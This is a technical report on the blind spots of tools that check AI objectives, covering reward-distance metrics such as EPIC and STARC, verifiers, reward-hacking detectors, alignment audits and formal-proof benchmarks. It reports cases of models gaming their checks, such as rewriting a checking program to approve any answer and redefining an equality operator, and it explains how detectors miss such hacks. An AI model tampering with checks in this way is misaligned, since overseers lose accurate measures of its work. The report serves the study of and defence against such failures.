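# Documenting the known blind spots of tools that check AI objectives

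## What the tools check and what counts as a blind spot

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring their behaviour. The system produces an answer or takes a series of actions, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward function defines the system's objective in practice, because the designers' intentions affect training only through it.

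Most of the things people want from an AI system, such as a truthful answer or a well-built program, have no formula, so developers train on a substitute that a computer can calculate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes three sources for this substitute: people's preferences, the judgements of another AI model, and programs that check results. Developers use human or AI preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which of two responses the judge would prefer and then scores new ones. The checking programs run code against tests or compare a final answer with an answer key. Wang and colleagues write the intended objective as r*(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y, and the training reward as r̃(x, y). They call the difference r* − r̃ the "proxy gap". It exists partly because the substitute gives many different responses the same score,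 so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designer of the objective did not intend. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a substitute reward is "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. The everyday sense is wider because it includes exploits that raise the score without changing the quality of the work. In a production example from Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision at identifying defects did not change. Researchers also use the term for cheating on tests that carry no reward. In those cases,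 NIST, the US standards agency, goes by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment that scores a model's training performance separately from whether it solved the task. The model must combine a few numbers, each used once, into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can use 3, 5 and 7 to reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. The puzzle is in one file and the program that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the checking program returns "True". A second score, not used in training, records whether the expression solves the original puzzle. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, on about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then applied reinforcement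 learning. The training score climbed while the true score collapsed. In the final evaluation, the model cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the checking program so that it approved any answer. Without the contaminated examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

The problem predates language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the course.

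Khalifa and colleagues could measure the gap because they could easily compute a true score with arithmetic. Developers who train a system to write reports or maintain software have no such score, so they use other tools to check whether the objective is the one they intended.

### Four kinds of tool

Metrics that compare reward functions take two of them as input, usually one under test and one trusted reference, and return a distance. The pioneering metric is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), by Gleave and colleagues. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EPIC first converts both rewards to a standard form, which removes differences that cannot change the best behaviour, and then measures how closely they correlate. The distance puts an upper limit on how much performance a developer could lose by training on one reward instead of the other, and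 it can be calculated without training a system. The result depends on the coverage distribution, the probability distribution over situations on which the metric compares the two functions. EPIC also leaves out how the environment responds to actions. Two later approaches, DARD and STARC, include this, according to *STARC* (2023). Some STARC metrics track worst-case losses slightly better, but they need a calculation that can take about as much computing as the training it was supposed to replace, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

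Verifiers take a single output, often with a reference answer or a set of tests, and return accept or reject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts them by what they compare the output with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and test whether it equals the key, but one that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2". Execution-based checkers run the output, for example a program against unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the output against a reference. When developers train a system on a verifier's decisions, the verifier is the reward function, and its mistakes become part of what the system learns.

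Detectors read a record of what a system did, typically the task prompt and the full response with any use of tools, and return a probability that the record contains reward hacking. The user treats records above a chosen threshold as suspect. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf language models as detectors, with the threshold at 50%, on 5,021 prompt-and-response pairs from six public datasets. A detector sees only the record, which may not be enough. In a small experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model classified 40 runs from the task description, the transcript and the outcome, without any evidence from the machine that hosted the runs. It missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones.

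Alignment audits examine a trained model, sometimes along with its internal activations and training data, for objectives or tendencies that its developer does not want. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a language model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then searched for it with behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internal workings, and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (2026) also evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. An audit is useful even when a check of the reward function finds no problems, because a system can learn an objective that differs from the one its reward function scores.

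### Names for the errors

A verifier makes a wrong accept when it passes an incorrect output and a wrong reject when it fails a correct one. A detector or audit produces a miss when it fails to flag a real problem and a false alarm when it flags legitimate behaviour. Papers call all of these "false positives" or "false negatives", but "positive" means "correct" in work on verifiers and "hacking" in work on detectors.

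| What happens | Plain name | Usual term in papers |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier passes an incorrect output | Wrong accept | False positive |
| A verifier fails a correct output | Wrong reject | False negative |
| A detector or audit fails to flag a real problem | Miss | False negative |
| A detector or audit flags legitimate behaviour | False alarm | False positive |

When the model rewrote the number puzzle's checking program, a verifier that accepts the result has made a false positive in Gupta and Joshi's terms, while a detector that rates the same run as clean has made a false negative in the terms of Quan and colleagues. Readers who assume that "low false-positive rate" means the same thing in both literatures will therefore misjudge the risk. For a verifier, it means that few incorrect outputs earn a reward. For a detector, it means that few innocent runs are flagged, and it doesn't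 measure how many hacks the detector misses. Among the detectors that Quan and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Nano had a false-positive rate of 35.3% on benign responses and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.2%.

Gupta and Joshi define the wrong-accept rate as the share of *incorrect* outputs that the verifier passes, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a verifier passes 5% of incorrect answers and all correct ones. If a weak system produces 900 incorrect and 100 correct answers, the verifier accepts 145, of which 45, or nearly a third, are wrong. What counts as incorrect depends on what the designer wants. If the aim includes valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a wrong accept.

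None of these words quite fits the metrics that compare reward functions, because those metrics return a distance. The closest equivalent to a miss is a small distance between two reward functions that would produce very different behaviour.

### Four ways to fail

A blind spot is a class of failures that a tool cannot detect, or detects far less often than readers would expect from its headline result. The simplest source is a wrong answer from the tool. Testers can count these errors by running the tool on cases whose right answer they already know.

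A tool can also fail to return a verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or produces unreadable output. Its verdict rate is the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict. Xin (2026) explains in *Where the Verifier Fails* that this rate needs to be measured separately, because a verifier that crashed on every input of some type would otherwise get credit for never accepting a wrong answer. Few verdicts were lost in the tests by Quan and colleagues, where Llama 4 Scout gave a readable verdict on 4,993 of 5,021 responses.

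Other failures lie outside the tool's claimed scope, meaning the types of failure or input that its maker says it handles. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so their figures do not apply to longer ones. That limit is reasonable for an experiment, but anyone who monitors agents through long jobs needs to know about it. Xin scores each verifier only on the types of input it claims to handle and lists the rest separately, because a program that only tidies up text is not defective for failing to extract an answer. However, a user who assumed the program could extract answers is affected much as if it were defective.

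The remaining failures are those nobody has thought of. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score in the boat race would reflect the goal of finishing, and they learned about the lagoon from the agent's behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 replaced the equality operator in a software library so that every comparison with the right answer returned equal. Testers can add a trick like this to their collection once someone has seen it. Until then, a tool's maker can only say that unknown failures may exist, without describing them or giving a rate. The maker can document only wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and classes outside the tool's scope.

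Running a second tool of a different design makes it possible to count some of the first tool's misses, though not the hacks that both tools miss. METR searched one set of runs with an AI monitor and by manually checking suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two hacked runs, only the monitor found another two, and only the manual check found a fifth. METR concluded that its totals might be a significant underestimate.

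Testers can also plant failures. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), natural hacks covered only a few types, such as fabrication and picking favourable random seeds. The researchers therefore wrote a taxonomy of hacks and inserted examples into records of agents' work, which gave them 128 runs with synthetic hacks in addition to 41 with natural ones. Planting lets testers check tools on rare types of failure, but only types already in the taxonomy.

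### How an untested type disappears behind a headline rate

Suppose that a detector's maker tests it on 100 hacks, all of type A or type B, and it catches 95. The maker reports a catch rate of 95%. In use, a fifth of the hacks are of type C, which nobody tested. If c is the unknown catch rate on type C, and the detector does as well on A and B in use as it did in the test, then

overall catch rate = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × c = 0.76 + 0.2c.

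The overall detection rate is 76% if the detector misses every type C hack and 96% if it catches them all. The headline figure of 95% is near the top of this range and is correct only if the detector also catches 95% of type C hacks, which the test did not measure. A user who trusts the headline figure would expect 50 misses in 1,000 hacks, but the actual number could be anywhere from 40 to 240.

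The range is 20 points wide because type C makes up 20% of the hacks. Further testing on A and B won't narrow it below that, but a modest test on type C will. If the maker plants 50 type C hacks and the detector catches 20, then c is roughly 40% and the overall rate roughly 84%. The range also somewhat understates the uncertainty, since a test of only 100 hacks leaves room for luck. A 95% confidence interval for the result on A and B runs from about 89% to 98%, which stretches the overall range to about 71% to 98%. A maker who has never looked for type C is also unlikely to know what share of the hacks it makes up.

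Quan and colleagues found something similar in real data. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% of all cases correctly. Its accuracy was 99.7% on reward tampering, where a model alters the mechanism that calculates its score, but 67.4% on environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a test passes. At most 43 of the 5,021 cases were environment exploitation, so the 67.4% is only indicative, and getting all 43 wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. A larger weakness appeared on the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps. There, the share of hacks caught by the four strongest detectors with full results was 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower than on the other sources. Quan and colleagues caution that record length, tasks and the mix of hacks also vary by source, so the comparison does not identify a cause.

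Makers of these tools can state such limits in four ways. First, they can disclose the assumptions behind a verdict. Wahi asks this of studies that use an independent evaluation, which should state what the evaluation measures instead of treating it as infallible. Second, they can declare which failures and inputs a tool covers. Xin does this by publishing a table of what each verifier claims to handle, so that others can contest it. Third, they can measure errors on each type of known failure, which in the example above would replace the unknown c with an estimate. Fourth, they can have the tool abstain on cases it cannot judge. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that abstaining helps only if there is a proven bound on errors in the remaining cases or a sound fallback for the cases set aside, because setting aside uncertain cases does not remove confident mistakes.

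## Disclosing the assumptions behind a verdict

The maker of a tool can often state some of its limits before testing it, because they follow from how the tool works. Anyone who has read the code of a string-matching verifier knows that it will reject a correct answer written differently from the key. Similarly, EPIC compares two reward functions on a sample of situations, so it cannot detect a difference that lies entirely outside the sample.

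A stated assumption covers more failures than a test can. Testers who plant failures get a miss rate only for the types they thought of. An assumption describes the condition that makes the tool fail, so it also covers cases nobody has seen yet. For example, a detector's maker can state in one sentence, without running an experiment, that the detector reads only the transcript of a run. Users can then infer that it will miss any hack that leaves no trace there.

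Disclosure works only if the maker knows what the tool assumes and the user can judge whether those assumptions hold for the task at hand. Researchers who build program analysers have debated both conditions for more than a decade, and some have measured how often makers don't know their own tools' assumptions.

### What program analysers leave out on purpose

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it, for example to find ways private data could leave a phone. The analysis is sound if its result accounts for everything the program could do when it runs, so a sound analyser that reports no leak has ruled leaks out. A sound analyser must include any behaviour it cannot rule out, so it also reports some behaviour that never occurs. The fewer of these false reports an analyser makes, the more precise it is.

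The two aims conflict over features such as JavaScript's "eval", which runs a piece of text as code. The text may come from a user or another website, so the analyser often cannot determine what it contains. If the analyser treated eval as able to do anything, it would raise an alarm on most programs that use it. Practical analysers therefore tend to treat eval as doing nothing unless they can work out the text in advance, so they miss any leak that runs through it.

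*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by specialists in program analysis, reports that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that avoided such choices. They coined the word "soundy" for an analyser that handles most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few features that experts know are difficult. They did not object to the practice, because handling every feature soundly usually makes the results too imprecise to use, and bug finders and code editors work well enough without full soundness.

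They complained that papers hid the choices. A typical paper on Java would mention in passing that it treated reflection, which lets a program decide while running which code to call, "as in past work". It would not mention code that a program loads while running. Experts could fill in the gaps, but other readers could easily conclude that the analysis was sound.

The manifesto therefore calls on researchers to explain the general implications of their unsound choices and to measure the effect on the programs they analyse. Measurement matters because the name of an ignored feature doesn't show how much program behaviour the tool misses. For example, a JavaScript analyser may be described as "sound modulo eval", but very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval altogether. An analyser that ignores reflection will probably miss most of a program like Eclipse, a large tool for writing software.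 The manifesto also suggests comparing an analyser's results with what programs do when they run.

They had little data to meet this second demand. They asked recognised experts by email and in person, but nobody could point to a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features such as unsafe type casts. Experts could list the ignored features from memory, but finding out how much those features mattered would have taken new research.

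### Assumptions that the makers had not written down

The manifesto dealt with features that experts knew their tools ignored. In *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation*, Bonett, Kafle and colleagues (2018) looked for assumptions missing from the papers and documentation of analysers that search Android apps for leaks of private data.

The researchers planted leaks in real open-source apps. They wrote a short piece of code that reads private information and sends it somewhere exposed, such as reading the phone's time zone and copying it to the device log. A program then inserted this code at the start of every method and in callbacks, the pieces of code that Android runs in response to events such as a button press. Sometimes it put the reading and sending steps in different callbacks, or passed the data through a series of transformations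 in between. A second program operated the apps automatically, and the researchers discarded every leak that did not run. They then ran three analysers on the apps and counted the leaks that each one missed. For FlowDroid, the most widely used of the three, they also looked for the causes by building the smallest app that reproduced a miss.

The researchers deliberately left out well-known limits, such as reflection, and any that the tools' papers already stated. An analyser that fully disclosed its assumptions should therefore have caught nearly everything that remained.

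Bonett and colleagues inserted 7,584 leaks into seven apps and confirmed that 2,026 ran. FlowDroid missed 987 of these, or 48.7%. Argus missed 73.1% and DroidSafe missed 4.1%. These rates don't estimate how many real leaks the tools miss, because the researchers deliberately chose awkward places and a single flaw can account for hundreds of misses. The number of distinct flaws is more informative. The researchers traced FlowDroid's misses to 13 flaws, none of which appeared in FlowDroid's paper or documentation. Their analyst needed less than an hour for each flaw.

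The most consequential flaw concerned fragments, modules that app developers use to build screens. FlowDroid 1.5 did not model them, although more than 90% of the most popular apps on Google Play used them. At least 13 research tools were built on that version, and the gap was not mentioned in any of their papers. Bonett and colleagues wrote a fix, which FlowDroid's developers accepted, but the next two releases still missed the leaks.

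Another flaw came from changes in Android. FlowDroid relies on a list of callbacks, and after its release Google introduced a type of menu with its own callback. The assumption that the list was complete became less true, even though nobody had changed the tool. A disclosure of this assumption would have needed to name the Android version the developers had checked the list against.

Bonett and colleagues also ran the 13 minimal examples through six other analysers. IccTA and DidFail, which reuse FlowDroid's code, had all 13 flaws. Their makers would have missed all 13 if they had documented only the parts they wrote themselves.

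In *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2020) extended the work to eight more apps and examined Argus and HornDroid in detail. They found 12 more undocumented flaws, nine in Argus and three in HornDroid. They checked all 25 flaws against the full set of seven tools and found each one in at least two of them, even where the tools shared no code. Tools with the same goal apparently tend to share blind spots. Some flaws that developers had fixed returned in later versions.

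A tool can have a formal proof of soundness and still rely on undisclosed assumptions. HornDroid was the first Android analyser with such a proof, but it missed leaks in which the app read the data and exposed it inside "onCreate", the method that Android runs when it opens a screen. A proof of soundness applies to the analysis as its designers described it mathematically, so it does not rule out errors in their description of Android or in the program that carries out the analysis.

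These studies support a weaker version of the case for disclosure. Makers can state in advance the limits they chose, but they also rely on assumptions they inherited or never noticed. Bonett and colleagues report that specialists in program analysis already knew about some of the 13 flaws, while others surprised FlowDroid's own developers. The same researchers carried out both studies, on tools with a single purpose, so the counts do not carry over to other fields. But the studies do show that a list of assumptions can look complete and still omit important ones, so makers have reason to report how they searched for assumptions as well as what they found.

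### What EPIC ignores by design

EPIC is a better candidate for disclosure because most of what it ignores follows from two formulas. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines it for rewards that depend on a transition. When an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′, it receives the reward R(s, a, s′), where R is the reward function. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

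In the first step, EPIC converts each reward function to its "canonically shaped" form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E means an average, S and S′ are drawn independently from some distribution over states, and A is drawn from some distribution over actions.

This step removes potential shaping, which designers often use to help an agent learn faster. The designer gives every state a score Φ, such as its closeness to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. The agent then gains reward for progress and loses it when it retreats. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because the other terms cancel. The agent cannot change where it starts, so its best behaviour stays the same.

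To see how the formula removes the shaping, write m for the average of Φ over the distribution of states. Adding the shaping to R changes the four terms of the formula, in order, by

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

The sum of these changes is zero, so a shaped reward and the original have the same canonical form.

In the second step, EPIC draws transitions from the coverage distribution, calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them, and converts it to a distance:

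D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

EPIC therefore ignores potential shaping, positive rescaling and the addition of a constant. This is by design, since none of these can change which behaviour is best. In an example on a small grid, one reward function gives a reward only at the goal and another rewards each step towards it. The two look quite different, but their EPIC distance is zero.

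EPIC also ignores how the environment responds to actions. In the same grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards with different penalties for leaving a path. Both rewards lead to the same best route if every move succeeds, but to different routes if the agent sometimes slips, because one penalizes a fall far more heavily. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 in either case. That distance is useful to a developer who may later use the reward in a slippery environment, but misleading to one who never will.

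### How a small distance can hide a large loss

If the coverage distribution gives no weight to a state, the reward in that state does not affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that broadly covers plausible transitions, and built a reward function called Mirage to show what can happen without one.

In their test, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The Mirage reward is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent that moves at random rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal has even less reason to go there. The researchers calculated the distance of Mirage and several learned reward models from the true reward under three coverage distributions. They also trained agents on each reward and scored them by the true reward.

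| Coverage distribution | Mirage | Model learned from reward labels | Model learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| Expert's actions | 0.00005 | 0.034 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| True return of the trained agent | −30.4 | −5.5 | −5.6 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2, so the two learned models did nearly as well as possible. A developer who used random or expert coverage would have preferred Mirage to both. Only the mixture includes enough wandering on both sides of the wall to expose Mirage.

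Mirage is an artificial case. Gleave and colleagues tested four learned models, and the EPIC distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, while the ranking never changed. EPIC is apparently robust when a reward is slightly wrong in many places, but it is weak when the error is concentrated in places that are rarely sampled.

An example shows how large such an error can be. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions in every state, and the true reward depends only on the action. It is 1 for 500 actions and 0 for the other 500. The proxy is the same except that it gives 1 for one action that should get 0. The coverage distribution includes all actions equally often, so the two rewards differ on 0.1% of it. Because the rewards depend only on the action, canonical shaping only subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation.

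The true reward has an average of 0.5, the proxy has an average of 0.501, and their product has an average of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.501 = 0.2495, and their standard deviations are both almost exactly 0.5. The correlation is therefore 0.2495 / 0.25, or about 0.998, and the EPIC distance is about √(0.002 / 2), or 0.032.

In the maze, the model learned from reward labels had a similar distance, and training on it produced a near-expert agent. Here, an agent that always takes the faulty action gets the maximum proxy reward at every step and a true reward of zero. An agent that does the task perfectly gets the same proxy reward, so training could produce either one, and it will probably produce the cheating agent if the faulty action is easier to find.

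Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on this kind of loss. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the proxy, the true return that a developer gives up by optimising R_B is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that neither optimal agent, at any moment, is more than K times as likely to make a given transition as the coverage distribution is to include it. Suppose that γ is 0.99, so that the most an agent can earn in the example is 100, and that ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward, about 0.71. If K were 1, the formula would limit the loss to about 36. But the cheating agent takes the faulty action every time and the coverage distribution includes it once in 1,000 times, so K is at least 1,000 and the limit rises to about 36,000. The theorem is still true, but it tells the developer nothing, because nobody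 can lose more than 100.

No threshold on the distance solves the problem. In this example, if the faulty transition makes up a share p of the coverage distribution, the distance is approximately √p. A fault that appears once in a million transitions gives a distance of about 0.001, and one that never appears gives zero. The cheating agent loses everything in all of these cases. Training also favors whatever earns high reward, so it may increase K. The later discussion of limits that change during training covers this problem.

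Developers rarely know K in advance. Calculating it requires knowing how the best agents behave under both rewards, which Gleave and colleagues point out is often infeasible to find out. After training, developers can get a rough idea of K by checking how often the agent makes transitions that were rare in the coverage sample.

### The guarantee that STARC offers instead

*STARC* makes two main objections to EPIC. The first is that EPIC's limit on losses depends on the size of the reward function, ‖R_A‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst possible agents earn almost the same total. A loss that is tiny compared with ‖R_A‖₂ could then be as large as the whole gap between the best and worst agents. The paper proves that EPIC gives no limit relative to this gap, whatever the environment.

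The second objection is that a positive EPIC distance may not matter. The paper proves that some pairs of rewards rank all possible agents the same way in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. EPIC can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

One way for a STARC metric to put a reward in standard form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state that the environment produces after action a in state s, and V is the expected future reward of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This removes potential shaping, as EPIC does. It also removes differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states. Suppose that an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Paying 1 in both states is equivalent to paying 2 in one and 0 in the other, because the agent can't control which one it reaches.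 The metric then divides each standardised reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

The guarantee has two halves. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of an agent under the true reward and the proxy, and let d be the distance. Suppose the proxy rates agent π₂ at least as highly as agent π₁. The first half states that there is a constant U for which

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

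so a small distance limits the loss from any change that the proxy approves of, measured against the whole range of possible returns. EPIC's original limit covers only agents that are optimal under one of the two rewards. The second half states that there is a constant L for which some pair of agents loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, so a large distance always means that a large loss is possible. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all agents the same way. The paper also shows that any other metric with both halves of the guarantee must agree with STARC metrics up to constant factors.

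The experiments support the theory, within limits. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC. In larger environments, developers must estimate the distance by sampling, and the estimates were less accurate. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its potential-shaped copy was about 0.9, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for the exact opposite of the reward was about 1.7. The estimates put the rewards in the correct order, so they can rank candidates, but their absolute values are of little use.

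STARC does not solve the problem in the 1,000-action example either. The standardised rewards there are the same as EPIC's, and with the usual measure of length the STARC distance is about 0.063. The cheating agent loses the entire range of returns, so U must be at least 1 / 0.063, or about 16. With a million actions, U would need to be at least 500. The theorem guarantees that some U exists for a given environment, but a developer who knows the distance but not U cannot calculate a limit on losses.

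Choosing between EPIC and STARC partly means choosing which assumptions to accept. EPIC needs no knowledge of the environment, so a developer can use the same distance when the system moves to a new one, but its guarantee is weaker than STARC's. With STARC, the developer has to recalculate the distance using the new environment's responses. STARC's theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, although developers can calculate the metric without that assumption.

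### What a disclosure for EPIC should contain

A developer who reports an EPIC distance should state that the metric by design ignores differences due to potential shaping, positive rescaling and constants, and that it does not account for how the environment responds. This disclosure is the same for every use of EPIC, so it could be a standard paragraph.

The remaining disclosures depend on the particular comparison. The most important is the coverage distribution, including how the developer sampled it and which plausible situations it rarely or never includes. The Mirage case shows that stating the sample came from "random actions" is not enough, because readers would have to work out for themselves that random actions seldom get round the wall. Giving distances under several distributions would help, since a large gap between them is a warning. The developer should also give an estimate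 of K or state that there isn't one, in which case the distance does not limit the loss.

The disclosure should also identify the reference reward that candidates were compared with. Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have the true reward, so Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in learned from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. Readers need to know ε, or that nobody has measured it.

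For Mirage, a useful disclosure might read: "The distance from the true reward is 0.017 on transitions from random actions in the training maze. These transitions rarely include the far side of the wall. The distance is 0.397 when the sample includes expert runs. We have not estimated how often a trained agent would visit the far side." The first sentence alone would make Mirage look like the best candidate in the table.

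### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof seems to need the fewest assumptions of any check. In the programming language Lean, people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Developers use Lean to train AI systems to prove theorems, rewarding them for accepted proofs, and to test them on benchmarks. Because the kernel has checked each solution, people often treat the results as reliable without further review.

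*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains which part of a formal benchmark's result is certain. A person or a language model translates a problem stated in ordinary language into Lean, the system under test writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and the benchmark's software counts the successes. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the Lean statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means the same as the original problem.

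A translation can go wrong in several ways. One Lean statement in the benchmarks included the inequality to be proved but omitted the second half of the problem, which was to determine when the two sides are equal. Another had contradictory conditions, which made the theorem trivially true because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of ordinary arithmetic. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A translator who overlooks this can write a statement that looks right but is false or much easier to prove than intended. In other cases the translation was fine but the original problem was wrong, as with a number theory problem whose solution formula had two variables swapped.

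This report counts a proof of a weakened statement as a wrong accept if the aim was to solve the original problem. An accidentally false statement has the opposite effect, because the kernel will reject every attempt to prove it, including one based on a correct idea for the original problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench), which with their forks and subsets made up 13 variants and about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs to search the Lean statements for common hazards, such as division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero, and these produced 4,833 findings.

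The audit does not give an error rate for the benchmarks. Most of the findings are warnings about arithmetic that may be harmless, and when the researchers used a language model to filter the ProverBench warnings, it removed 35% of them without discarding any confirmed problem. The total also counts a problem more than once if it appears in several variants. Only 398 findings are mechanically certified, and 199 of these are cases where a ProverBench file uses an axiom or a placeholder instead of a proof. The programs found concrete counterexamples to 79 statements. The audit does show that faults are common enough to affect results, and that kernel checking had not removed them.

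To measure the effect on scores, the researchers also hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults and ran two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After correction, one solved three and the other solved two. Impossible problems therefore lower a prover's score, while weakened problems raise it. The provers' pass rates fell on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired the weakened statements. The two effects can partly cancel in the same benchmark, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

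An AI system can also find a gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning on its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the Lean statement until Aristotle produced a trivial proof.

Lean has a built-in command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, so a reader can see whether the proof uses any beyond the standard ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks check this list. The check would catch a proof that cites the problem itself as an axiom, which is possible in benchmarks that mark unsolved statements with Lean's usual placeholder. They also recommend up-to-date versions of Lean, because a bug let one proof-writing command report success even though the result had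 not passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed by a DeepSeek prover depended on this bug.

The list of axioms does not show whether the statement is the right one. *ProofGate*, an audit method for Lean provers, separately considers whether the proof is faithful, whether the statement matches the original problem, and whether the statement is empty. A failure on any of these undermines a reported pass rate. The method uses mechanical checks to inspect axioms and find banned commands. It also searches for counterexamples, which can prove a statement false, but failing to find one does not prove it true. Its alignment score only estimates how well the statement matches the original problem.

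Language models can help check whether a translation preserves the original meaning, but they do not settle the question. On 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was much better at spotting a missing condition than at judging whether a complete-looking translation preserved the meaning.

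More recent models have found errors that human reviewers missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that its makers translated by hand from papers in the journal and then reviewed. They ran three rounds of audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and checked the results themselves. The audits revealed translation mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The makers corrected all the problems before release and know of no others since, although the release is recent. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026.

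## Declaring which failures a tool covers and limiting its verdict to them

When a toolmaker discloses an assumption, users still have to work out which failures it leads to. For example, someone who learns that FlowDroid relies on a list of Android callbacks still has to find out which leaks the tool misses as a result. The toolmaker can save users this work by taking a list of failures that other toolmakers also use, declaring whether the tool looks for each one, and limiting the tool's verdict to those it does look for. Users can then check whether the declaration covers the failures that worry them.

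A declaration of this kind helps only people who read it, because the tool can still return "clean" on an input that falls into one of its declared gaps. Some proposals therefore also limit the verdict to the failures the tool covers.

### A format for coverage claims

Software security already has a shared list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives a number to each known kind of flaw in software and hardware. Number 79, for example, is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. By 2011 a growing number of vendors of code analysis tools reported their findings by CWE number, but buyers still could not tell which kinds of flaw a tool had looked for. *Coverage Claims Representation (CCR)* (2011), a draft from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the list, is a format for vendors to give buyers that information.

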